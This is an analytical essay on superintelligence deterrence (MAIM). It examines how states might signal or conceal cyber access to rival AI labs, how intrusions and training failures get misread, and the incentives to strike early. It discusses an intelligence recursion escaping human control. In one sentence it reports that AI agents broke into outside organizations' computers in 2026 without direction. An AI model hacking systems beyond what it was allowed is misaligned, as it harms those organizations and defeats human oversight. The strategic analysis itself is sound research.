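Their main subject is hacking into the systems that control nuclear weapons, and they worry most about break-ins that the victim never notices. In a crisis, a country whose missiles had been secretly disabled would act as if they still worked, while its opponent knew they didn't. Both would expect to come out ahead, so neither would have much reason to back down. Deterrence could fail in a similar way with AI, even if the threat were real, because a government that trusted its lab's security might start an intelligence recursion that its rival was able and willing to stop.

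The proposal can tolerate very little doubt. In the earlier example of a project worth 20 times its cost, the builder would hold back only if it put the chance of successful sabotage above 95%. It has to estimate that chance without seeing the access:

chance of successful sabotage = (chance that the access exists) × (chance that its owner would use it) × (chance that it would work)

A builder that was 90% sure the access existed, 90% sure the saboteur would use it and 90% sure the sabotage would work would put the combined chance at 73% and go ahead. Even if it had no doubts about the saboteur's willingness or skill, it would be deterred only if it were more than 95% sure that the access existed. A heavy penalty for failure, as in the earlier example, would roughly halve the combined chance needed to deter it. (All these figures are invented.) So a government whose rival only half believes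 in its secret access has a strong reason to threaten punishment too, preferably with weapons it can show.

### Readiness as common knowledge

Hendrycks and colleagues write that deterrence requires each side's readiness to sabotage the other's project to be "common knowledge", meaning that both sides know of it and each knows that the other knows. They want this partly because a rival that understands the escalation ladder is less likely to mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war.

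A government can meet part of the demand without giving up secrecy. It can announce that it would sabotage a recursion without saying how, much as it can promise to defend an ally without publishing its war plans. But the announcement reveals only its intentions. The rival still has to guess whether the government could carry out the sabotage, and a state with no access could make the same announcement. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists signaling intent and defining escalation thresholds among the "wicked" problems of deterrence, which seems right.

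*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes three options for the owner of a weapon that works only while it is secret. The owner can conceal the weapon, which deters nobody; claim to have it, and probably not be believed; or demonstrate it, which lets the opponent work out a defense. The United States faced this choice in the 1960s, when it was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and it kept that ability secret. When a spy ring told the Soviets, they took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to regain some of the ability they had lost.

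States sometimes reveal such secrets. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?*, a later article in *International Security*, argues that they are more likely to do so when they can replace the capability they expose and when the adversary may not be able to respond. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States revealed that it had been listening to Soviet air-defense radio. It had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air-defense bureaucracy was slow to change. The United States allegedly hid CANOPY WING, a program for disrupting Soviet military command, because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it relied on fairly easily.

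By this standard, a foothold in an AI lab's software is a poor one to reveal, because the lab has skilled staff who can replace passwords, machines and code within days. Access through equipment in a data center or its power supply is more suitable, since the owner may need months to replace the equipment. Gartzke and Lindsay allow for this exception, suggesting that an attacker could reveal implants in hard-to-reach hardware and still have time to extract concessions. But the threat would last only until the target had removed the implants.

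### Signaling without revealing everything

A state can advertise its general skill instead of any particular access. Gartzke and Lindsay think the United States probably gained some deterrence from the exposure of Stuxnet and from Edward Snowden's leaks about the National Security Agency, although American officials wanted neither. Such a reputation discourages serious challenges in general, but a rival learns much less from it about whether a particular lab is vulnerable this month. It also gives every lab a reason to improve its security. A state without a famous record would gain little from advertising its skill, however good its access.

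A government could also reveal a capability while misleading its rival about how it works. Green and Long describe how the United States apparently did this in the 1980s, letting the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked but deceiving them about how. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft. A government inside a rival's lab might similarly show the rival's leaders an unpublished research result and mislead them about where it came from. This would prove that the government could read the lab's files, but not that it could stop the lab's work. The lab would also start searching everywhere for the breach.

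A small act of sabotage is more convincing. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if other communication fails, early escalations can show a rival that it has crossed a line. David Abecassis, in his essay for MIRI, agrees that escalating step by step might demonstrate determination, which is hard to show otherwise. But the saboteur would probably lose the foothold it used. It would also have to admit responsibility, at least privately, because the rival might otherwise blame a software fault or the wrong country. And a minor disruption would not show that the saboteur could cause a major one.

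The easiest option for a state with access is to say nothing and let the rival suspect the worst. Large states already assume that foreign intelligence services are trying to get into their AI companies. But the former officials who testified to Congress in July 2026 warned mainly about theft, and a lab that expects theft may not expect sabotage. Suspicion also prompts searches, and a lab that has just finished one may become overconfident that its systems are secure. An intruder that the search missed can't correct that mistake without revealing its access.

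### The 2019 reports about Russia's power grid

The best-known attempt to signal with implants concerned Russia's electricity grid. On June 15, 2019, the New York Times reported that the United States had placed potentially disruptive code inside the grid and other targets. Bloomberg's summary, *U.S. Ramps Up Online Attacks on Russian Power Grid, NYT Says* (Waller, 2019), notes that American probing went back to at least 2012 and had become far more aggressive over the previous year. There was no evidence that the Americans had turned off any power. Earlier that week, national security adviser John Bolton had said the United States was telling Russia and anyone else conducting cyber operations against it, "You will pay a price."

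The message was less clear than Bolton's words. The Moscow Times' *Russia Thwarts U.S. Cyber Attacks on Its Infrastructure* (2019) reports that The New York Times suggested nobody had told President Trump about the intrusions, and that Trump said the story was untrue. The 2019 defense authorization act may explain how he could have been left uninformed. It let the defense secretary approve clandestine operations of this kind, according to Just Security's *U.S. Cyber Command, Russia and Critical Infrastructure*.

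Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin spokesman, responded that if American agencies were doing this without informing their head of state, cyberwar against Russia might be a "hypothetical possibility", as UPI (2019) reported. Russia's energy ministry said the grid had "a high level of protection", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Energy Ministry Says Grid Is Safe, Despite Report on U.S. Cyberattacks* (2019). An unnamed security source told Russian news agencies that Russia saw such attempts and neutralized them. The United States could not disprove that last claim without pointing to implants the Russians had missed.

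Herbert Lin of Stanford University thought the episode weakened the usual argument about secrecy. Lin (2019), in *U.S. Cyber Infiltration of the Russian Electric Grid*, noted that American officials had not objected to publication. That would have been foolish if they had only one way into the grid, so they presumably had several. Revealing one might then make the threat credible without losing the ability to carry it out.

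Lin's inference is reasonable, but it depends on the attacker having other footholds that defenders can't find by studying the known one. Jensen (2019), in *What a U.S. Operation in Russia Shows About the Limits of Coercion*, emphasizes that such a signal sacrifices at least the less valuable tools and the intelligence they were collecting. Because America's adversaries use similar hardware and software, China could also learn from the American methods and protect its own networks.

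Jensen also argues that access shows capability but not resolve. Russia had to judge whether the United States would really black out Moscow over election interference, when a nuclear-armed government might take the blackout for the start of a larger attack. The columnist Leonid Bershidsky (2019), in *Russia's Power Grid Is an Easy Target for U.S. Hacking*, instead took the officials' apparent cooperation with the newspaper as a signal that they could attack Russia without White House authorization, which is an alarming message and an odd one to send on purpose.

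Outsiders can't tell whether the signal worked, because if Russia launched no attack afterward, it may never have planned one. An article in War on the Rocks notes that we almost never see deterrence succeed, especially in cyberspace, where even the attacks are often invisible.

A threat against an AI lab would be harder to make believable than one against the grid. The reported threat to Russia was to punish it, and almost any serious blackout would have done that, so the United States could lose some of its access and still carry out the threat. MAIM threatens to stop one particular project, so a government with three ways into that project's lab would give up much more by revealing one.

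The confusion about Trump's role could easily recur. Green and Long note that very few American officials have a full picture of the country's secret capabilities, and that those who do are usually senior and busy. A diplomat warning China about a recursion might not know whether the United States could do anything to stop it, and would then have little chance of being persuasive.

### The dispute over red lines

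Even a credible threat has to be tied to an act both sides can recognize. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of maiming gives states "leverage to demand transparency measures from rivals, such as inspection". Abecassis calls this circular. To threaten a project for crossing a red line, a state must be able to tell when the project crosses it. If the state needs inspections to tell, it can't use the threat to get them.

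Ordinary espionage offers a partial solution. It only has to reveal enough about a project to justify demanding an inspection, even if it can't show exactly how far the project has gone. The state making the threat could then treat refusal, which is easy to see, as the red line. But a government may refuse inspectors because it fears they will steal its research, so the threatening state might attack a harmless project. Abecassis thinks that escaping the circle would require threats against assets with no clear link to dangerous AI. He describes this as an apparently unprecedented kind of blackmail, which states would have reason to resist. They might also cheat, so any transparency gained this way would need careful checking.

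Standing access would help a state spy well enough to make the first demand. But the state can't safely reveal that access to prove it can attack, because the state could then lose it just when it needed to watch for a recursion.

Abecassis also expects "salami slicing", in which a state approaches a forbidden goal in steps too small to justify a response. For example, people at a lab might choose half of its experiments this year, a quarter next year, and the year after only approve what their AI systems propose. No single step would seem worth an attack. Monitoring a project's stated purpose doesn't help much, because a model trained to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research, and developers can extend its abilities after training in ways they did not foresee.

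For these reasons Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at producing advanced chips or gathering enough of them to train frontier models. A foreign government could monitor these activities more easily than a lab's research methods. But such a line would also block or delay a great deal of useful AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM already has a workable red line in the intelligence recursion. They say disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AI systems were engineering its successors without people. This red line works for that extreme case but is less useful for a lab that keeps a few people in the process, perhaps only to stay on the permitted side.

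Hendrycks and Khoja's more important argument is that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. They point out that American generals have left unclear how destructive a cyberattack on infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. Laws also work with deliberately vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some thresholds, including "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), are too vague to be useful, but they expect continuing talks between governments to clarify what each will tolerate.

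Ambiguity is a decent answer to salami slicing, because a rival that doesn't know where the line is may stop well short of it instead of going right up to it. But in the nuclear case, the only uncertainty is about when the United States would launch its missiles, since nobody doubts that it could. With MAIM, the rival may be unsure both of what would trigger sabotage and of whether the saboteur has any access. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that vagueness about capability doesn't itself deter, and at best lets a weak state pass for a strong one.

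The trigger for sabotage is also harder to see than a blackout. Millions of people would notice if a cyberattack took down the American grid, but only insiders and spies would know that a lab had stopped using human researchers. A saboteur that misjudged the lab would have trouble proving to others that it had acted for a good reason, especially if the red line was vague.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

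As of late 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government is known to have a policy of threatening to disable the other's AI projects. American policy is better documented. An executive order published in June (Federal Register, 2026) is meant to harden American information systems and protect American ingenuity from theft by adversaries. This conventional defensive policy is hard to reconcile with MAIM's advice to preserve mutual vulnerability.

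The "AI Force" that President Trump announced on September 19 sounds like a more likely candidate to sabotage foreign labs, but neither of the two news reports cited here mentions that task. ABC News' *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026) reported that Trump likened it to the Space Force and said it would look out for the "bad" aspects of AI. Its tasks were unclear, and Congress would have to act to make it a new branch of the military. Three days later, *Trump wants an ‘AI Force.’ What would that actually look like?* (Graham, 2026) still had few details about its mission, authority or place in the government.

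Trump also promised not to hinder the AI industry in any way. CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* (2026) reported that he dismissed as a hoax the fear that a superintelligence could threaten human existence. A president who holds that view could still want to stop China from gaining a decisive advantage. But China would have little reason to believe an American threat to sabotage a project on the grounds that it might escape human control.

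At the end of September the White House released an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with industry. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The evidence about China is thinner, and readers abroad could easily miss a warning published by one of its ministries. Recent American accounts describe China's Ministry of State Security as a customer for hacking. In August 2026 the Justice Department seized internet domains behind tools that a group of Chinese contractors had used to scan and break into networks. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that the group's targets included NASA and the Senate, and that the company it worked for had the ministry and the Chinese military among its clients.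 These operations are evidence of an interest in access, but they don't reveal a policy on rival AI projects. If an American official found the same contractors inside an AI lab, no known Chinese statement would help the official decide whether they had come to steal the model or to sabotage it.

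## How a discovered intrusion is read

An official who finds hackers in an AI lab's network has to judge their purpose from the traces they left. Those traces may show how the hackers got in and which machines they reached, but seldom what they meant to do next. Even if a government broke in only to watch for an intelligence recursion, its rival could conclude that an attack was coming.

### The cybersecurity dilemma

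In what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, one state takes steps to protect itself, other states feel threatened and respond, and everyone may end up less safe. Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) extended the idea to hacking. Political scientist Jon Lindsay, reviewing the book in *Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), breaks the argument into three steps.

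A state that may want to attack a network in a future conflict has to break in long beforehand. A state that only wants to defend itself also has a reason to break in, because hacking foreign hackers can reveal what they are planning. A state that discovers an intruder has reason to be afraid whatever the intruder came for, since the same access could support an attack. So each side breaks in for its own safety and treats the other's break-ins as threats.

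The second step is the least obvious, and Buchanan illustrates it with documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The National Security Agency (NSA) traced a group of Chinese hackers back to the computers they worked from and broke into five of them. It found the source code of the group's new tools and information about future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials. American defenders could use both to block later intrusions. But if the Chinese had noticed the NSA in their systems, they would have had no way to confirm that its purpose was defensive.

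Buchanan compares this with stationing troops on a rival's territory to watch for an invasion. That might improve a country's defenses, but everyone would call the deployment itself an invasion. Network intrusions count as intelligence gathering, which all states do and expect from one another, so governments are far more willing to carry them out.

Rebecca Slayton, another of the reviewers in Nye and colleagues, objects that states hack for their general security, not just to protect their own networks. The makers of Stuxnet, for instance, feared an Iranian bomb. Her correction makes the dilemma fit MAIM better, because a government watching a rival's lab fears superintelligence, not hackers. Its foothold still looks just as threatening to the lab.

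### Why reassurance is difficult

States can ease an ordinary security dilemma by choosing weapons that are plainly defensive, such as fortifications. Hackers have no equivalent, because spying and attacking begin with the same methods. According to a 2013 Chinese military textbook quoted in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020), an operator can turn surveillance into an attack by pressing a key. The paper also cites some evidence that the hackers behind the first Ukrainian blackout originally came to spy and later changed their plans.

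Investigators have some clues to an intruder's purpose. The computers that control industrial machinery hold little worth reading, so an intruder there is more likely to be preparing an attack. A burst of messages between hidden code and its operators may mean an attack is imminent, but routine spying can produce the same burst, and an attack can come without one.

The other familiar remedy is to signal restraint. An intruder can't tell a lab that it is only looking around without exposing its access. Even if it did, the lab would have little reason to believe the promise, because the intruder could change its mind without the lab noticing. In his book, Buchanan recommends signals that require a sacrifice, such as telling manufacturers about unknown software flaws so that everyone can fix them. This signal would be believable because the government sending it would lose some of its own ways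 into other systems, but a government that relied on MAIM would be reluctant to send it for the same reason.

MAIM also makes reassurance harder. An ordinary spy can deny any intention to attack, but a government that has announced it would sabotage a recursion can only promise not to do so yet. The threat works only if the rival believes that crossing the red line will bring sabotage and that staying behind it will not. Discovering a foothold in a lab that has stayed behind the line gives the rival reason to doubt that restraint will protect it.

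An advantage for attackers is one of the conditions that make a security dilemma severe, but Slayton doubts that hackers generally have one. Buchanan replies that leaders' beliefs matter more than the facts, and that American and Chinese officials widely believe attackers have the advantage. His reply is sound as a point about the security dilemma, and it also means that better security at the labs would calm a government only if its leaders trusted that security.

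### A crisis between the United States and China

Buchanan and Cunningham examine how a discovered intrusion might turn a political crisis into a fight. In their scenario, each country has broken into the other's important networks months or years earlier. Then an unrelated incident, such as a collision between military aircraft, starts a crisis. Both governments expect hacking and search their networks more carefully, so they are most likely to find old intrusions when they are most suspicious. Given time, they could trace the intruder, remove it and check for damage, but in a crisis they may feel they don't have it.

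Leaders who discover an intrusion might use force because they fear an imminent cyberattack. Buchanan and Cunningham call this inadvertent escalation, since the intruder may not have intended an attack. Leaders who already had reasons to fight might also use the discovery as an occasion to do so. But leaders might hold back because they expect a cyberattack to do little harm, or because they take the threat seriously but think a war would be worse.

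Several things make inadvertent escalation more likely. Military leaders may fear losing systems they need to win, and people tend to assume the worst of an adversary during a confrontation. Anger makes them more willing to take risks. Senior officials may also know little about hacking and make decisions without the specialists who regard such intrusions as routine. This lack of expertise would be a bigger problem after an intrusion into an AI lab, because a good adviser would have to understand both hacking and the training of large models.

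American officials have misread an intrusion before. In 1998, at a time of tension with Iraq, hackers entered the American military's logistics and communications networks. The general in charge of information operations worried that they could disrupt a deployment, and parts of the government began preparing a response. Investigators then found that the hackers were three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor. The incident, known as Solar Sunrise, did not lead to a conflict, but there was no major crisis at the time.

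The United States seems to have thought more about this danger than China has. Under President Obama, any American cyber operation likely to have significant consequences needed the president's approval, even if it was meant only to collect intelligence. The first Trump administration loosened these rules in 2018, confident that it could manage the risk. Chinese military writers recognized that spying and attack look alike, but Buchanan and Cunningham found no sign that they had considered how discovered spying might cause a crisis. In 2020 the United States had a hotline dedicated to military cyber incidents with Russia, but not with China.

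Buchanan and Cunningham conclude only that they can't dismiss the risk. Their Chinese sources were scarce, and some are now more than a decade old. They concede that the same evidence could mean that leaders on both sides accept such intrusions as normal. No crisis of this kind had occurred, so they had to infer from doctrine and procedure how leaders would behave.

Their analysis mostly concerns military networks. Leaders who think a cyberattack would do little harm have a reason to ignore an intrusion. But if they believed a superintelligence project would decide the balance of power, an intruder who could ruin it would seem much more dangerous. They would still have the other reason for restraint, which is that a war could harm them more than losing the project.

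### One foothold in an AI lab

An intruder who controls a senior engineer's account might read progress reports, copy the model or interfere with its training. The lab would find the same stolen password in each case. Hendrycks and colleagues put espionage on the first rung of their escalation ladder, and in their example they put model theft on the next rung with covert sabotage. The ladder is therefore of limited help to a victim who has found an intrusion but doesn't know what the intruder has done.

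How a lab should respond to an intrusion depends on what the intruder did. If the intruder only read messages, the lab can close the compromised account and continue its work. If the intruder copied the model, the lab's own work is intact but a rival has caught up, and the lab's government may want to sabotage that rival. If the intruder tampered with the training, the lab can't trust the model until it has checked it. A cautious lab will check the model in all three cases, so it may lose days or weeks of work to spying alone, roughly as much as it would lose to a small act of sabotage.

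The US government has already had to interpret intrusions that had done no damage. American agencies found Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers, in networks that run power, water and transport in the United States. In 2024 the agencies publicly concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a conflict. *Operational Preparation of the Homeland*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, takes the same view of this and related campaigns, describing them as an attempt to delay American forces in a crisis and weaken public confidence in the government.

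When the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon was found in American water companies, Washington was willing to infer an intention to attack from access alone. That inference was fairly easy to defend, because a water company has few secrets that a foreign government would want. An AI lab has many, so a foothold there should be less alarming, since the intruders have an obvious reason besides sabotage to be there. But Chinese officials could still reason as Washington did if they found an American foothold in the cooling system of a data center in China.

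A government that wanted only to monitor a rival could limit itself to office systems. If the rival found the foothold, it would then have more reason to read it as espionage. It still could not be certain, because office accounts often lead to more important machines. The government would also give up the access it needed for most kinds of sabotage.

### Misjudging the project

The lab and the intruder can each misread the other. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that MAIM requires states to observe rival projects more accurately than they are likely to manage.

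He divides the errors into false positives and false negatives. In his example of a false positive, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips, concludes that it is surging toward superintelligence and sabotages what was really a national cloud-computing service. In a false negative, American spies miss an important new model design, and China reaches superintelligence before anyone responds. A government can reduce one kind of error by changing how much evidence it demands before acting, but this increases the other kind, and only better information reduces both.

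Arnold gives several reasons to expect states to have poor information about each other's AI progress. States can count chips and data centers, but progress also comes from better algorithms and more efficient use of data, which are harder to see. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with a model that had cost much less to develop than its American rivals. Progress may also come too quickly for spies to report it in time. Work is spread over many sites, with at least a dozen frontier labs in the United States alone, and states have strong incentives to mislead one another about their progress.

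The obvious remedy is more spying, and Arnold's last objection is that this could itself cause escalation. It is hard to tell a state that watches a rival's lab for dangerous progress from one that is stealing research to get there first. The United States and the Soviet Union tacitly allowed each other some espionage, but botched missions still caused dangerous moments. Arnold thinks it an open question whether either side would accept the other's spying as the price of stability. (He also fears that uncertainty would tempt both sides to strike first.)

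A government with more footholds in a rival's labs is less likely to attack a harmless project, but the rival is also more likely to find one of the footholds and take it for preparation to attack. Inspectors whom both sides had agreed to admit would avoid that risk, because both sides would know why they were there.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they blame the race for superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that states would be frightened and badly informed in any such race, and that MAIM at least recommends talks and verification. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks abandoning MAIM would remove the danger of false positives. It is less effective against the objection to espionage, because a government in the same race can still choose how many hidden footholds to keep in a rival's labs.

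### How often training fails anyway

A lab may also suspect sabotage where there is none, because large training runs break down often. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Faulty hardware caused about 78% of them.

Newer and larger runs fail more often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists the causes of 678 interruptions in a Meta training job on about 32,000 chips. The engineers could not explain 7 of them, or 1%. The paper estimates that at 100,000 chips something fails every 18 minutes, or 80 times a day. If 1% of those failures also went unexplained, the lab would have an unexplained failure on most days even without sabotage.

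The hardest faults to recognize are silent data corruptions, in which a chip calculates wrongly without reporting an error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to them, and that Google estimated one occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. In the newer Meta job, such corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, but each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring numbers out of the model's two trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. An investigator who expected sabotage could easily have taken this for tampering.

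Chinese companies have the same difficulty. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) reports 38,236 failures with clear error messages over three months, and 5,948 without. The same symptom can come from a broken chip or a programmer's mistake. Because idle chips are expensive, ByteDance's system removes whole groups of suspect machines and restarts the training before anyone has found the exact cause. This is sensible engineering, but a lab that works this way may never learn whether a failure was deliberate.

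Neither Meta's list of causes for the newer job nor ByteDance's includes sabotage. There may have been none, or nobody may have recognized it.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the difficulty of telling an attack from a broken chip gives the saboteur cover, and they expect some attacks to cause little diplomatic fallout. This is hard to reconcile with their wish for common knowledge, which is supposed to keep anyone from misreading an attack, because the victim may also mistake a broken chip for an attack.

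A defender of MAIM could answer that the saboteur can stay hidden at first and admit responsibility later if it wants to send a message. That would explain the attacks it admitted, but the victim would still have to wonder about every other failure, and would have new evidence that some of them were deliberate.

### How suspicion adds up

Bayes' rule shows how a lab should combine such clues. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

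new odds = old odds × (how many times likelier the clue is if there is sabotage)

Suppose a lab starts by thinking there is a 2% chance that a rival is sabotaging its current training run. The run then fails in an unusual way that engineers can't explain, and such a failure is four times likelier under sabotage. The odds rise from 2:98 to 8:98, which is a probability of about 8%. The security team then searches the network and finds a foothold, which is ten times likelier under sabotage. The odds rise to 80:98, or about 45%. (All these figures are invented.)

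Suppose rivals sabotage 20 of 1,000 such runs. If the unusual failure occurs in 40% of the sabotaged runs and 10% of the others, it appears in 8 sabotaged runs and 98 innocent ones. If the search then finds a foothold in half of those 8 and in 5% of those 98, both clues are present in 4 sabotaged runs and about 5 innocent ones. A lab that raised the alarm whenever it saw both clues would be wrong slightly more often than right, and would miss 16 of the 20 sabotaged runs.

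The calculation assumes that the two clues are independent once we know whether there is sabotage. It also assumes that the lab knows the ratios, which no real lab does. Small changes matter a lot:

| Change to the example | After the failure | After finding the foothold |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 8% | 45% |
| The failure is an ordinary one, equally likely either way | 2% | 17% |
| A harder search finds more spies, so a foothold is only 3 times likelier under sabotage | 8% | 20% |
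| Rivals spy on most labs, so a foothold is only 2 times likelier under sabotage | 8% | 14% |
| A rival has threatened sabotage, so the starting chance is 10% | 31% | 82% |

Large runs fail often, so the factor of four can't apply to every unexplained crash. It applies only to a failure that is rare in runs nobody has sabotaged, such as one that keeps returning after engineers replace the suspect machines. The lab also has to avoid counting the same clue more than once. Three failures might all come from one bad server, but if the lab multiplied the odds by four for each, it would reach 57% without finding any foothold.

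The last two rows of the table show two opposing effects of MAIM. If every great power kept standing access to its rivals' labs, finding a foothold would be normal and therefore weak evidence of sabotage. But under MAIM, governments are also meant to make their readiness to sabotage widely known, and a lab that believes them will start out more suspicious. With both changes, the final figure is 47%, so the effects nearly cancel on these numbers.

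Even if the 45% estimate is correct, a government must still decide what to do. Some leaders would wait for more evidence, while others would consider a nearly even chance of losing the project too high to ignore. The calculation also depends on leaders reasoning calmly about the clues, and Buchanan and Cunningham give several reasons why they might not.

### Tolerance and attribution

States have long tolerated one another's spies, which is the best reason to think that a discovered foothold would usually not cause a crisis. Lindsay notes in his review that states hit by large espionage campaigns, and even by disruptive attacks, have done nothing, imposed sanctions or responded quietly. He thinks the contest between spies and spy-catchers may even help to avoid war, because each side learns what the other cares about. Sabotage also puts the intruder's source of intelligence at risk, so a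 government should expect most intruders to keep watching rather than attack. This supports the lower ratios in the table.

Buchanan calls the evidence mixed. When he wrote, no government had answered a cyberattack with a military strike, but officials had sometimes described plain espionage in military terms. During a long Russian campaign in the late 1990s, a deputy defense secretary told Congress that the United States was in the middle of a cyber war. Buchanan fears that leaders will make the same mistake in a crisis, when they are less restrained. Lindsay's argument seems stronger in peacetime. His examples are less reassuring about a lab close to superintelligence whose rival has threatened to disable it, because past victims of espionage seldom thought their survival was at stake.

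A victim often can't tell who attacked it, but Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution. This is right as a point about deterrence. The builder may even be more cautious if it has several capable rivals and can't tell which of them would act.

But the reply concerns a decision that the builder makes before starting the project. The risk of misreading arises later, when the builder has found a foothold or suffered a strange failure. How it should respond depends heavily on whether there was an attack at all and, if so, who carried it out. Chinese military texts that Buchanan and Cunningham cite recommend false flags, which make an intrusion look like another party's work. A third country could also benefit from sabotaging an American lab and letting Washington blame Beijing.

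If two rivals in the worked example are equally likely to be behind the foothold, the 45% chance of sabotage means there is about a 22% chance that any given one of them sabotaged the run. A government that retaliated against one would be wrong more than three times out of four, either because nobody had sabotaged the run or because the other rival had.

The intruder may not be a government either. Nina Kollars, another reviewer in Nye and colleagues, observes that skilled hackers move between working for states, companies and themselves. In 2026, AI agents also broke into outside organizations' computers without any government directing them.

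Kollars suggests that this uncertainty may make victims less willing to escalate, since they can't be sure that a state is to blame. Poor attribution could therefore prevent some retaliation while making any retaliation that does occur more likely to hit the wrong country. But this restraint depends on leaders recognizing that they are uncertain. In the Solar Sunrise case, some leaders feared that Saddam Hussein's hackers were responsible until investigators found the teenagers.

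## Pressure to use access before it is lost

A government with cyber access to a rival's lab has to decide when to use it. Striking early may wreck a harmless project and start a conflict for nothing, but a government that waits for better evidence may lose the ability to strike. First-use pressure is the incentive to use a capability now because its owner may soon lose it or events may make it useless.

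Critics of MAIM often run together three sources of this pressure:

- perishable access, because the lab may find the foothold and close it
- a closing window, because the rival's project may soon be too far along to stop, even if the foothold survives
- mutual fear, because each side may expect the other to strike first

They have different causes, so a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

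### Older ideas about striking first

The theory of mutual fear comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a householder with a gun comes downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is reasoning the same way. Their fear escalates only because shooting first gives an advantage, since a wounded man may not be able to shoot back. Bombers parked on open runways created the same danger in the Cold War.

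A state whose AI lab is sabotaged can usually still retaliate, because its military hackers work elsewhere and can attack the saboteur's own labs. Mutual fear of a first strike is therefore weaker between AI projects than between vulnerable nuclear forces, although the difference shrinks if a lab's models do much of its government's hacking.

The closing window belongs to the theory of preventive war. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why states fight when a bargain would spare them both the cost. One of his answers is that a state that is growing stronger can't bind itself not to use its strength later. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) works out when this leads to war. The shift in power has to be so large and fast that nothing the rising state can concede today makes up for what it could take tomorrow. Suppose a declining state would end up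 with 35 out of 100 if it fought now, after paying for the war, but only 10 if it waited. It will fight unless its rival can hand over enough at once or make a promise it believes. (All the numbers in this section's examples are invented.)

A state that is ahead may also attack. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that push states toward preventive war over AI. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that war is unlikely overall, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI) than to stop a rival from gaining one. Standing access would be useful for either purpose.

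A state with perishable access faces something like a closing window, because its own weapon is losing value. In their work on hacking nuclear forces, Gartzke and Lindsay noted that a cyber operation may give a state an advantage that soon disappears, and so a reason to act before it does. The pressure to act can therefore rise even when nothing has changed inside the rival's project.

### When waiting stops paying

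A small decision model shows how strong this pressure can be. A government believes with probability *p* that a rival's project is decisive, meaning that the government would lose *D* if the project succeeded. Sabotage works with probability *s* and brings the government a loss of *C*, which includes the expected harm from retaliation. If the government waits one period, it learns whether the project is decisive in time to act, but with probability *h* it loses its access first.

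Waiting pays if the project turns out to be harmless, because the government saves *C*. The chance of that is 1 − *p*. Waiting hurts if the project turns out to be decisive and the access has gone, because the government has missed an attack worth *sD* − *C*. The chance of that is *p* × *h*. Acting now is therefore better when

*p* × *h* × (*sD* − *C*) > (1 − *p*) × *C*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*sD* − (1 − *h*)(*sD* − *C*)).

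Suppose sabotage works 60% of the time and does the government 20 units of harm, while a decisive rival project would do it 100. If the government cannot lose access, it should wait until it is certain that the project is decisive. If it has a 10% chance of losing access, it should act once it is at least 83% sure. That threshold falls to 50% when the chance of losing access is 50%, and to 36% when the chance is 90%.

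Now suppose the government thinks there is a 50% chance that the project is decisive. Its access looks safe, so it waits. Then an informant reports that the lab will replace its passwords and search its machines next week, and *h* jumps from 10% to 90%. The government should now strike, although it has learned nothing new about the project. The sweep may be routine, or the rumor false. Labs that fear intruders therefore have a reason to carry out such sweeps without notice.

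A crisis increases this pressure because it prompts both sides to search their systems for intruders. The victim searches as a precaution, but an undiscovered intruder may lose its access if it waits to use it.

The model's assumption that the government will learn the truth in time to act favors waiting, but alarms about a rival's project may be false and hard to check. If the government learned nothing by waiting, it should strike whenever *p* exceeded *C*/*sD*, or 33%, however secure its access was.

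A government can also lose its opportunity because the project becomes impossible to stop. Let *w* be the chance that this happens to a decisive project before the government learns the truth. The chance of missing the opportunity is then 1 − (1 − *h*)(1 − *w*), which replaces *h* in the calculation. If *h* is 10% and *w* is 40%, this chance is 46% and the threshold falls from 83% to 52%, so a government can be under pressure to act soon even when its access is nearly secure.

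Mutual fear works differently, because a state may fear an attack even from a rival whose project it thinks is harmless. But that fear is a reason to strike only if striking would prevent or weaken the attack.

### The hair-trigger criticism

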